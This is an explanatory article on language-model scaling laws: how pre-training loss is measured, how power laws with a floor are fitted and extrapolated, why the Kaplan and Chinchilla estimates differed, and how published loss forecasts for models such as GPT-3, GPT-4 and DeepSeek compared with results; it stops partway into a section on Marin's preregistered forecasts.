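# Scaling Laws as a Forecasting Tool: How Predictions of Falling Pre-training Loss Have Turned Out, and How to Weigh the Record

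## What pre-training loss is and what a scaling law predicts

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers build one in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of text. Post-training is everything that follows, chiefly fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever led to success. Scaling laws mostly concern pre-training. They are fitted formulas that relate the quality of a model's predictions to its size, the amount of text it trained on and the computation used in training.

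The idea became central to the field in 2020, when *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues) reported that prediction error fell along smooth curves, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Developers have since used such curves to plan expensive training runs, and forecasters have used them to argue that AI would keep improving, often against people who expected it to stall.

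### From a sentence to a loss

Models process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used, a word averaged about 1.4 tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the measure of prediction error with a short sentence, "I really like chocolate".

In this example, which uses invented numbers, each word of "I really like chocolate" is one token. After "I", a model gives "really" a probability of 5%. After "I really", it gives "like" 30%, and after "I really like", it gives "chocolate" 2%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, without their minus signs, are 3.00, 1.20 and 3.91. Their average, 2.70, is the model's loss on the sentence. If the model had given "chocolate" 4%, the loss would have been 2.47. "Chocolate" would probably still not have been its first guess, so a test that marks answers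 right or wrong would not have shown the improvement.

Pre-training loss is this average taken over a very large number of tokens. Researchers also call it cross-entropy or log-perplexity, and they measure it in nats when they use the natural logarithm. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. For the chocolate sentence it is about 15, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as someone choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

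Real models do much better than that, particularly on computer code. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post of November 2026 by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. The conversion is simple arithmetic:

| Log-perplexity (nats per token) | Perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token (geometric mean) |
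|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |

Small reductions in loss per token compound over a passage. If the loss falls by 0.15 nats per token, from the equivalent of 2.5 equally likely options to 2.1, the probability that the model gives to a whole 100-token passage is multiplied by *e*¹⁵, or about three million.

A loss figure is usually informative only if it comes from held-out data, which is text that developers keep out of training and use only for measurement. Otherwise a model could score well by having memorised the test. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million of their 23 billion tokens for this purpose. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, instead used the loss on the training text itself. They reasonably justified this shortcut by pointing out that their corpus held more text than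 the runs consumed, so each passage was still new to the model when it made its prediction.

Loss figures from different sources usually can't be compared, partly because some text is more predictable than other text. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, had a loss of 0.337 bits per byte on code from GitHub and 0.675 on a large collection of books. OpenAI measured its figures on its own internal codebase, so a value of 0.76 there is not comparable with a value near 2 on web pages. Developers also use different tokenizers, the components that cut text into tokens. With longer tokens, a model makes fewer but harder predictions per page, so an equally good model has a higher loss per token. Measuring loss in bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the raw text, corrects for differences between tokenizers but not for differences in how predictable the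 text is.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

The inputs to a scaling law are also countable. Model size, N, is the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of training tokens, the tokens the model learns from. Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

A rule of thumb for training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of operations (FLOP), N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, comes to about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule is accurate enough for forecasting. When Hoffmann and colleagues counted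 operations in detail for six models of different sizes, their totals were between 1% below and 10% above the rule's estimate. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

The same compute can train a large model on less data or a smaller model on more, and the choice affects performance. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an earlier model with roughly the same compute budget, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and Chinchilla outperformed it on a large range of tests. Treating loss as a function of compute alone assumes that the developer splits the compute sensibly and follows a fixed recipe, meaning the architecture, the data mixture, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts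 the parameters) and its settings.

### The power law and its floor

In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor, whatever the starting value. In the fits of Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95 for both small and large models, as long as data and compute were not limiting performance.

That cannot go on forever, because it would end in a loss of zero, and text is not fully predictable. Someone who writes "I really like" may go on to chocolate or to jazz, and no amount of training will tell a model which. The best it can do is to give each continuation its true frequency, and a loss remains even then. If two continuations are equally likely, for instance, that remainder is 0.69 nats. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, therefore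 wrote the loss as a constant plus a power law. The constant is the irreducible loss, or floor. What lies above it is the reducible loss, and only this part follows the power law:

L = E + k · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, E is the floor, k is a constant that depends on the recipe, and α is an exponent that determines how fast the loss approaches the floor as C grows. The logarithm of the reducible part of the loss, L − E, is log k − α log C, so plotting it against log C gives a straight line with slope −α. This is why researchers plot scaling laws on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples.

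The same formula gives the price of progress. To shrink the reducible loss to a fraction r of its present value, a developer has to multiply compute by r^(−1/α). The starting point does not appear in that expression, so each equal proportional step down costs the same multiple of compute. Suppose that ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, which is close to the rate that the fit of Hoffmann and colleagues implies when the split is right. With an invented floor of 1.70 and a reducible loss of 1.00 at the start, the figures run as follows:

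| Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.00 | 2.70 | |
| 10²¹ | 0.70 | 2.40 | 0.30 |
| 10²² | 0.49 | 2.19 | 0.21 |
| 10²³ | 0.34 | 2.04 | 0.15 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.24 | 1.94 | 0.10 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.17 | 1.87 | 0.07 |

Each further drop in loss of the same absolute size requires a larger multiple of compute. Lowering the loss by 0.1 nats means multiplying compute by about two from the top row of the table, and by more than thirty from 10²⁴ FLOP.

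So the total loss flattens even when the law holds perfectly, and smaller gains from each tenfold increase are what the law implies. Returns to scaling have always diminished. The short note *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* suggests that the useful form of the complaint about diminishing returns is that results have been worse than the known power laws predict.

How much further loss can fall depends on its floor, which nobody has measured directly. In theory the floor is the entropy rate of the text, which *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) treats as strictly a property of the data, not the model. In practice, researchers infer it by extending loss curves beyond the measured range. Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate for language even from the largest models of 2020. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a floor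 of 1.69 nats per token. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier guessed about 1.7, based on the point where two of their trends would contradict each other, but they called the numbers highly uncertain. The two groups also used different text and tokenizers, so the agreement may well be luck.

Estimates of how much loss is still reducible depend heavily on the assumed floor. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses a working floor of 0.593 bits per byte, and its best reference model, Kimi-K2-Base, has a loss of 0.638. On those figures, only about 7% of that model's loss is still reducible. With a floor of 0.55, the share would be about 14%.

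The power law is an observed regularity. Why cross-entropy follows it "remains unclear", according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). A textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), advises reading it as a local empirical model, since slopes can differ between experimental regimes. There is theoretical work on the question, but forecasters can't yet use a theory to predict where loss will depart from the power law. Most of the case for extrapolating it therefore has to come from how earlier extrapolations turned out.

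### The law, the trajectory and the value of scaling

A claim that scaling "has hit a wall" may be about the scaling law, the trajectory of loss, or the value of scaling, and evidence about one is often not evidence about the others. The scaling law predicts the loss that a given training recipe and amount of compute will produce. The trajectory is how the loss of the best models changes over time, which depends on budgets, chips, new recipes and what companies choose to train. The value of scaling is how much capability a given fall in loss brings.

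The philosopher Toby Ord drew nearly this distinction in a forum comment, though he wrote about the yearly growth of training compute rather than the trajectory. He thought the scaling laws might well hold without a kink, so showing that they hold does not rebut him. He doubted that compute was still growing as fast as before and that each tenfold increase was still as useful in practice.

A scaling law predicts loss from compute, so loss can stop falling for years without the law failing. Suppose that a company's models follow the table above exactly. In its first year it trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and gets a loss of 1.87. For the next two years it needs most of its chips to serve customers and run reinforcement learning, so it pre-trains each new model with the same 10²⁵ FLOP and gets the same loss. In the fourth year a new data centre opens, the company uses 10²⁶ FLOP, and the loss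 drops to 1.82. A chart of loss by date would show a plateau and then a sudden drop, even though every model had the loss the law predicted for its compute. If the company had instead used 10²⁶ FLOP in the third year and still got 1.87, the law would have failed, but the chart by date would have looked the same up to then.

Something like the harmless version seems to have happened in 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how this appeared to confirm headlines that scaling was dead. It reports two explanations, a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Neither is a failure of the law, since a run that uses less compute doesn't test what more would have done. Raschka welcomed OpenAI's chart of losses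 by date but, for the same reason, still wanted the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

The value of scaling doesn't always track pre-training loss. Capability can rise without a fall in loss, because post-training can also improve a model. IT之家 reports, from figures Anthropic released in December 2026, that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pre-training losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's version of a combined capability index. Very small falls in loss can also matter a good deal. Henighan and colleagues found that larger image models kept doing better at classification after fine-tuning, even at sizes where their loss was already levelling off towards its floor. OpenAI expects the same of language models, with smaller improvements in perplexity bringing larger gains in intelligence as the loss nears its floor. That is a conjecture, and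 the evidence from images doesn't settle it.

Before giving a probability, a forecaster therefore has to say which of these claims it is about. Assigning a probability to continued improvement is hard now because scaling laws have made many successful predictions, but there is a recent sign of a plateau. The forecaster starts by fitting a curve, checking how well such curves have predicted runs outside the fit, and estimating when the compute will be available and how much capability the predicted loss would bring. The record of earlier slowdown predictions then gives a base rate. The forecaster also has to work out what kind of plateau the new evidence shows before deciding how much it should count against the record of successful predictions.

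## Fitting a scaling law and extrapolating it

To forecast a large model's loss before training it, researchers train a series of much smaller models, fit a curve to their losses and extend the curve. Two curves can agree closely on the small models and still give different forecasts for the large one.

The method is older than large language models. As Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Small-Scale Experiments*, Cortes and colleagues (1993) and Hestness and colleagues (2017) studied how models improve with more data, and later work turned to parameters and compute. Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) published the formula that most researchers now use, and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) popularized it.

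### From small models to a forecast

The forecaster first chooses a training recipe and keeps it constant, because a scaling law describes only the recipe that produced it. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected the losses of 485 published models and found that the fitted constants often differed greatly between model families.

Next the forecaster trains a series of models that differ only in size and amount of training text. The smaller models need far less compute, because compute grows with the square of model size when tokens grow in proportion to parameters. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 1,024 runs with 34 million.

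The next step is to choose a formula, usually a power law plus a floor, and fit it to the data. A computer searches for the constants that bring the predicted losses closest to the measured ones. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses and scored the differences with the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. This keeps one bad run from distorting the whole curve. They also started the search from many different points, since it can settle on constants that fit better than any nearby values but are not the best overall.

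Before extrapolating, the forecaster should fit the curve without the largest runs and see how well it predicts them. A good match to the runs used in the fit is weak evidence that the curve will extrapolate, because a flexible enough formula will match almost anything. If the curve predicts the held-out runs well, the forecaster refits it to all the runs and reads off the loss at the target size.

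The forecast also needs an error estimate, which is commonly made with the bootstrap. The forecaster draws runs at random from the ladder, allowing repeats, fits the curve to that draw, and does this thousands of times. The spread of the resulting forecasts shows how much they depend on chance variation in individual runs. It doesn't cover the possibility that the formula is wrong, so it is useful to check the curve's errors on held-out runs too.

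Those misses are usually measured over a much shorter extrapolation range than the real forecast covers. This range is the compute of the predicted run divided by the compute of the largest run in the fit. In one set of experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues, the largest runs used 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and training Chinchilla took almost 200 times as much.

### Kaplan's formulas and Chinchilla's

Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate power law for each input, on the assumption that the other inputs were plentiful:

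| Input | Fitted law | Fall in loss from ten times the input |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 | 16% |
| Training tokens | L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 | 20% |
| Compute | L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 | 11% |

C is measured in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each). The law for compute assumes the best possible split between parameters and data. N excludes the embedding parameters, the table that converts each token into numbers the model can process. The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning. None of the three laws has a floor, a positive value below which the loss cannot fall.

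Hoffmann and colleagues put parameters and data into a single formula and added a floor:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Their published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the floor on the loss. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from a limited amount of training text.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens. Since C ≈ 6ND, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens for the same compute. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. At that point, a 1% increase in parameters would lower the loss by as much as a 1% increase in tokens, so shifting compute from one to the other would not lower it further. The best model size therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, both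 grow roughly as the square root of compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for model size in three ways. They first took the lowest loss that any training run had reached at each level of compute, which gave 0.50. They then fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes with each, and found the size with the lowest loss, which gave 0.49. The fitted formula gave 0.46. Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73.

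The difference matters a lot over a large range of compute. With a thousand times the compute, an exponent of 0.73 means 155 times the parameters and about 6 times the tokens, while an exponent of 0.50 means about 32 times as many of each.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the cause was the learning rate, which sets how large an adjustment the model makes at each training step. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for every model. Partway through such a run, the loss is higher than it would be if the schedule ended at that point. Short runs therefore looked worse than they should have, and the best runs on small compute budgets are short. As a result, small budgets seemed to need smaller models and longer training than they did, and the best model size seemed to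 grow faster with compute than it does.

That explanation is probably incomplete at best. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian and colleagues (2024) copied the older study's batch size, schedule and way of counting parameters, and got an exponent close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues first found. Kaplan and colleagues had then corrected for batch size, which lowered their exponent to 0.73. According to Lourie and colleagues, Porian and colleagues traced the discrepancy to how parameters are counted, how long the learning rate is warmed up, and whether settings are tuned separately at each scale. Choshen and colleagues cite the same work as a reason to doubt that learning rate decay needs such careful handling.

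In the original set-up, the learning rate rose gradually during a warm-up that lasted for the first 1.57 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, any model with fewer than about 80 million parameters would finish training before the warm-up ended. Many of the models in the 2020 study were about that small.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point out that embeddings make up most of the parameters in very small models but a small share in large ones. In one of their formulas, embeddings account for over 80% of the total in a model with one million other parameters, half in a model with about ten million, and under 4% in a model with 1.5 billion. Leaving them out therefore makes model size appear to grow much faster than the total does. Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's formula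 to simulate 20 models, ranging from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion. They fitted a power law to the results in the older way, without counting embeddings, and got an exponent close to 0.73.

So Chinchilla's formula looks much like Kaplan's when it is applied to small models and parameters are counted differently. Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 was the local slope of a curve that bends, and it was wrong for models hundreds of times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues still saw some bending at their largest compute budgets, so an exponent of 0.50 may also be a local slope.

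Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters on well-tuned small models and found that each gave a reasonable scaling law. This doesn't really contradict Pearce and Song, because Lourie and colleagues asked whether the law predicts loss. Near its minimum, loss barely changes with how a developer splits a compute budget between model size and data, so the best split is much harder to pin down than the best loss.

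The dispute was less damaging to loss forecasts than it looks, because both groups found that loss fell smoothly with scale. But the wrong split wasted compute. According to a later fit of Chinchilla's formula, which the next example uses, a well-split run could have matched the loss of Gopher, Chinchilla's larger predecessor, with about half the compute.

### One forecast, two fits

At Chinchilla's own size, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the published formula gives 0.083 for the parameter term and 0.163 for the data term. Adding the floor of 1.69 gives a predicted loss of 1.94. If a developer has ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly, parameters and tokens each grow by a factor of the square root of ten, to 221 billion and 4.4 trillion. The two terms shrink to 0.056 and 0.118, and the predicted loss falls to 1.86.

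In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked these constants. They didn't have the data, so they recovered most of it from a chart in the original paper, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. They fitted the same formula to 240 runs and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With the new constants, the two predictions become 1.97 and 1.92.

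They also found more precise versions of the original constants in comments in the paper's source file, including a β of 0.2849 instead of 0.28. The table applies all three sets of constants to the same models, with 20 tokens per parameter throughout:

| Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Original, as printed | Original, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.58 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
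| 4 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2.27 | 2.24 | 2.25 |
| 70 billion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| 221 billion | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.86 | 1.85 | 1.92 |
| 2.2 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.78 | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| No limit (the floor) | | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 |

At one billion parameters, well inside the range of the experiments, the unrounded original and the refit agree to two decimal places. At four billion they differ by about 0.01 nats, which is roughly how precisely Besiroglu and colleagues could read a loss from the chart. The gap widens above that, and their floors are 0.12 nats apart. It is hard to tell from small models whether loss is falling slowly toward a low floor or quickly toward a high one.

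This affects how a forecaster would interpret a new result. Suppose the 221-billion-parameter run had a loss of 1.92. The refit predicted that loss, so a forecaster using it would see nothing unusual. Someone using the unrounded original fit would have expected the same loss from a model that used a tenth of the compute, and might well conclude that scaling had stalled.

The original fit was wrong because the search program stopped before it had found the best constants. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the misfit over runs instead of adding it up, which made it so small that the program stopped early. One of the lead authors later confirmed this. The same mistake made their error bars far too narrow. They gave the exponent for model size as 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that this precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann and colleagues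 had probably done fewer than 500.

There was a sign of a problem with the published formula from the start. It implied that a developer should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20, following their other two methods. The refit removes this conflict by giving a ratio of about 20, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty. For runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, the refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

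The refit's floor has a standard error of 0.03, which again covers only random variation between runs. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with very few tokens per parameter and oddly high losses. Including them raises the floor to 1.89. The same experiments have therefore produced floors of 1.69, 1.82 and 1.89, so a forecast that depends on how much reducible loss remains should use a range of floors.

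### Choosing the formula

The case for including a floor is strong. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, tested several formulas on Pythia, a public family of models. They fitted each formula to the five smallest models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and predicted the loss of the 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameter models on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. A plain power law was off by 22% on average, and its prediction for the largest model was 0.50 nats too low. Adding a floor reduced the average error to 5.9%. On a second version of Pythia, trained on data with duplicate text removed, adding a floor reduced the average error from 22% to 10%.

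A formula with five terms fit the small models better than either of the others but predicted the large ones worse, missing by 33%. Five model sizes spanning a factor of 20 can't determine that many constants, so the extra terms fit the noise, and extrapolation magnifies it. Zhao and Ren advise widening the gap between the smallest and largest model instead of adding more runs within the same range.

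Even the standard formula may have more constants than the data can determine. When Choshen and colleagues compared fitted constants across model families, they found that A was closely correlated with α, and B with β. Three combinations of the five constants accounted for over 99% of the variation. The value of a single constant therefore means little by itself. For example, in the refit of Chinchilla's formula, B is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293, yet the curve fits the runs closely.

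Some researchers, notably Caballero and colleagues in 2023, use a broken power law, in which the slope changes at some point. A simple version with one break is

L = E + k · C^(−α₁) · (1 + (C/C\*)^(1/f))^(−f(α₂ − α₁))

The reducible loss falls with exponent α₁ well below the break at C\* and with exponent α₂ well above it, and f sets how gradual the change is. If α₂ is smaller than α₁, the reducible loss falls more slowly after the break.

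A broken power law is the natural way to describe a real change in the scaling law, and it can fit past curves that a single power law can't. But it has three more constants than a power law with a floor, and estimating them requires runs on both sides of the break. If the break lies above the largest run, the ladder contains no information about it, so a broken power law is more useful for checking whether a break has happened than for predicting one.

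Zhao and Ren also tried a log-quadratic surface, which makes the logarithm of loss a quadratic function of the logarithms of N and D. They fitted it to the reconstructed Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion parameters and predicted the larger ones, comparing it with power laws:

| Formula | Runs in the fit | Average miss on 23 of the 24 larger runs | Average miss on all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | All 221 | 1.92% | 1.96% |
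| Power law, trimmed | 205 with a loss of 3.15 or less | 1.34% | 2.34% |
| Log-quadratic surface | The same 205 | 0.79% | 1.86% |

The 23 are the larger runs with a loss of 3.15 or less. Judging by the figures, both trimmed fits missed the remaining run by about 25%, while the untrimmed power law missed it by about 3%. Trimming improved the forecast for ordinary runs but made it much worse for an unusual one. The last column is the fairer test because a forecaster can't select future runs by their loss, and the three formulas perform similarly on it.

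It is also an easy test, because the largest models had about 16 billion parameters, only four times the largest in the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes at each compute budget, so the predicted runs probably used little more compute than those in the fit. The log-quadratic surface would be a poor choice for a long extrapolation, because far enough from the data a quadratic either turns upwards or falls without limit instead of levelling off.

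### Which runs to include, and how large the errors are

Choshen and colleagues fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to their collection of published models, each time predicting the loss of the largest model in a family from the losses of smaller ones. Their best average error was typically about 4% of the loss. This was much better than assuming that the large model would do no better than the best small one, which gave an average error of 18%.

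An error of 4%, which is typical for a published family, is still large for a forecaster. In the worked example, ten times the compute lowered the loss by only about 4%, from 1.94 to 1.86. Part of the error is noise that no formula can remove, since retraining the same model from a different random start can change its loss by up to 3.5%. Errors in the level of the curve matter less than errors in its slope if the forecaster can anchor the curve to a recent large model with the same recipe.

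Choshen and colleagues found that including losses from the middle of training runs made predictions much better. Many earlier studies had instead trained a separate model for each amount of text, because mid-run losses were thought to be misleading. Losses from the very beginning of training are an exception. For some model families, including Pythia, leaving out the first 10 billion tokens cut the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.

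They suggest training at least five models. Larger models help by shortening the extrapolation, though not consistently, and a single odd model can spoil a fit. Cross-validation, which leaves out each model in turn and predicts it from the rest, didn't reliably identify the odd one. Training more models of different sizes protects better against this problem. With enough models, fits to the Pythia family gave reliable predictions for a model 34 times larger than any in the fit.

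A forecaster with very little data can borrow constants from another model family. Using published values for A and α, Choshen and colleagues predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model to within 1% from the training run of a 1-billion-parameter model. The same method failed for the OPT family, where predictions for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37% when made from the model with 8.7 billion parameters, 25% from the one with 13 billion and 15% from the one with 30 billion. Since a forecaster can't know in advance how well borrowed constants will fit, predictions made with them need a wide error range.

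Lourie and colleagues attributed unreliable fits mostly to tuning. They fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million, varying how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. With 4 combinations no scaling law was visible, and with 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

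Small models need careful tuning because good settings are rarer for them. About 8% of the combinations of settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. A forecaster who gives every size the same light tuning will usually overstate the losses of the smallest models most. That makes the fitted curve too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

Even with careful tuning, the floor was hard to estimate. Lourie and colleagues drew independent samples of 128 runs at each of four small sizes and fitted a law to each sample. The curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. Their tests support extrapolating by about a factor of ten in model size, and the researchers warn against using the curves to rank designs at much larger sizes.

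### How a bad fit shows

Most faults leave some sign in the ladder, if the forecaster looks for it:

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| The search for constants stops early | Error bars are too narrow for the number of runs, or a new starting point gives a better fit |
| Rounded constants | The formula misses most of the original runs in the same direction |
| No floor | The largest runs lie above the curve, by more as size grows |
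| Too many constants | Misses shrink on runs in the fit and grow on held-out runs |
| Poorly tuned small models | A wider search lowers their losses and flattens the curve |
| A learning-rate schedule that is too long for short runs | Short runs improve when they get a schedule of their own length |
| Very early losses in the fit | The forecast moves when the first 10 billion tokens are left out |
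| One odd model | The forecast moves a lot when that model is left out |
| Too narrow a ladder | Fits to different samples of runs have very different floors |

A change of recipe between the ladder and the large run leaves no such sign, and even a repair to the code can matter. Pythia's developers fixed some inconsistencies in their code and retrained the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and the losses of the two versions differ by 40%, according to Choshen and colleagues. Outside forecasters are particularly vulnerable to this problem because companies seldom publish the recipes of their largest models. Constants fitted to the recipes of 2022 are a better guide to how fast loss falls with compute than to the loss a new model will reach.

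## How predictions of loss have turned out

Few developers have published both a loss prediction for a large training run and the result. Nearly all of the published predictions were close, but the strength of the evidence varies a lot. Some developers gave the forecast and the measured loss as numbers, while others published only a chart showing the measured loss as a point near the predicted line.

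### Predictions by OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta

GPT-3 was the first big test. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters and plotted their losses against compute. The compute law that Kaplan and colleagues had published a few months earlier held for about two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations.

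The line in the GPT-3 chart was not quite a prediction fixed in advance, because its constants differ slightly from those in the law of Kaplan and colleagues. For a run of GPT-3's size, about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the earlier law gives a loss of 1.76 nats, while the chart's line, 2.57 · C^(−0.048), gives 1.73. The slope carried over, but the training text had changed too, so the 2% gap in the level is hard to interpret.

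To predict GPT-4's final loss, OpenAI trained small models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using any results from the run. This matters because a run's early results are a good guide to its final loss. Choshen and colleagues found that they could generally estimate a model's final loss about a third of the way through its training.

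GPT-4's final loss matched the predicted curve. But OpenAI published no figure for the error, and its chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so outsiders cannot check the result.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek fitted its curve at eight compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, trying about ten model sizes at each. A chart in *DeepSeek LLM* (2024) shows the curve passing close to the losses of two much larger models, with 7 and 67 billion parameters. DeepSeek describes this as extrapolating to 1,000 times the compute. By the 6ND rule, the larger model, which trained on 2 trillion tokens, used about 2,700 times the largest fitted budget. The paper also gives no figure for the error, and it isn't clear when DeepSeek settled on the prediction.

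*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) predicted a different kind of loss, the negative log probability that a model gives to the correct answers on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Meta measured this loss on small models trained with at most 10²² FLOP and extrapolated it to its largest model, which used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3,800 times as much compute. It then converted the predicted loss into a test score. The model scored slightly better than predicted, but this is only indirect evidence about the loss prediction, since errors in the two steps could have cancelled out.

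### The breakdown that Kaplan and colleagues predicted

Kaplan and colleagues also used two of their fitted laws to predict that their trend would fail and roughly where.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimates that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a larger model, so the amount of training text would grow slowly, as 4 × 10¹⁰ · C^0.26 tokens, where C is compute in petaflop/s-days. The paper's data law has loss falling as D^(−0.095), where D is the number of training tokens. Combining the two, the lowest loss that the available text permits falls only as about C^(−0.025). The paper's compute law has loss falling as C^(−0.050), twice as steeply on logarithmic axes, so the two lines must eventually cross. Beyond the crossing, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows, so at least one of them has to be wrong by then.

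"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated that its loss trends for compute and data would cross near 10,000 petaflop/s-days, at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. The paper warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The warning was fair, because recalculating with the paper's rounded constants puts the crossing at about 100,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.5 nats. The paper also used the loss at the crossing, about 1.7 nats, as its estimate of the lowest achievable loss, based on the conjecture that a model at that point would have extracted all the reliable information in text.

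Ten thousand petaflop/s-days is 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 used a little over a third of that amount, and DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model used just under the full amount. GPT-4 used far more, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI had fitted its curve to runs far below the supposed breakdown, and GPT-4's loss still fell on the curve, so there was probably no sharp break between those runs and GPT-4. But the curve included a floor on loss, so it already allowed for some flattening.

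The argument was sound, but it assumed a split of compute between model size and data that developers abandoned after Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it. If tokens instead grow as C^0.5, the lowest loss achievable with that data falls as C^(−0.0475). This is nearly the same rate as in the compute law, so the two curves cross at a level of compute more than thirty orders of magnitude higher.

So nobody ever tested the prediction under the conditions it assumed. A forecaster who read it in 2020 as the date when progress would stall would have been wrong. It was better evidence that one of the fitted exponents would not hold, and the exponent for model size turned out to be the one that didn't. The conjecture about the loss floor has held up better, though later fits don't settle it either.

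### Forecasts registered in public

The best-documented predictions come from Marin, an open laboratory that David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford in 2024. Before a large run, Marin preregisters its forecast by publishing the predicted loss where anyone can later compare it with the result.

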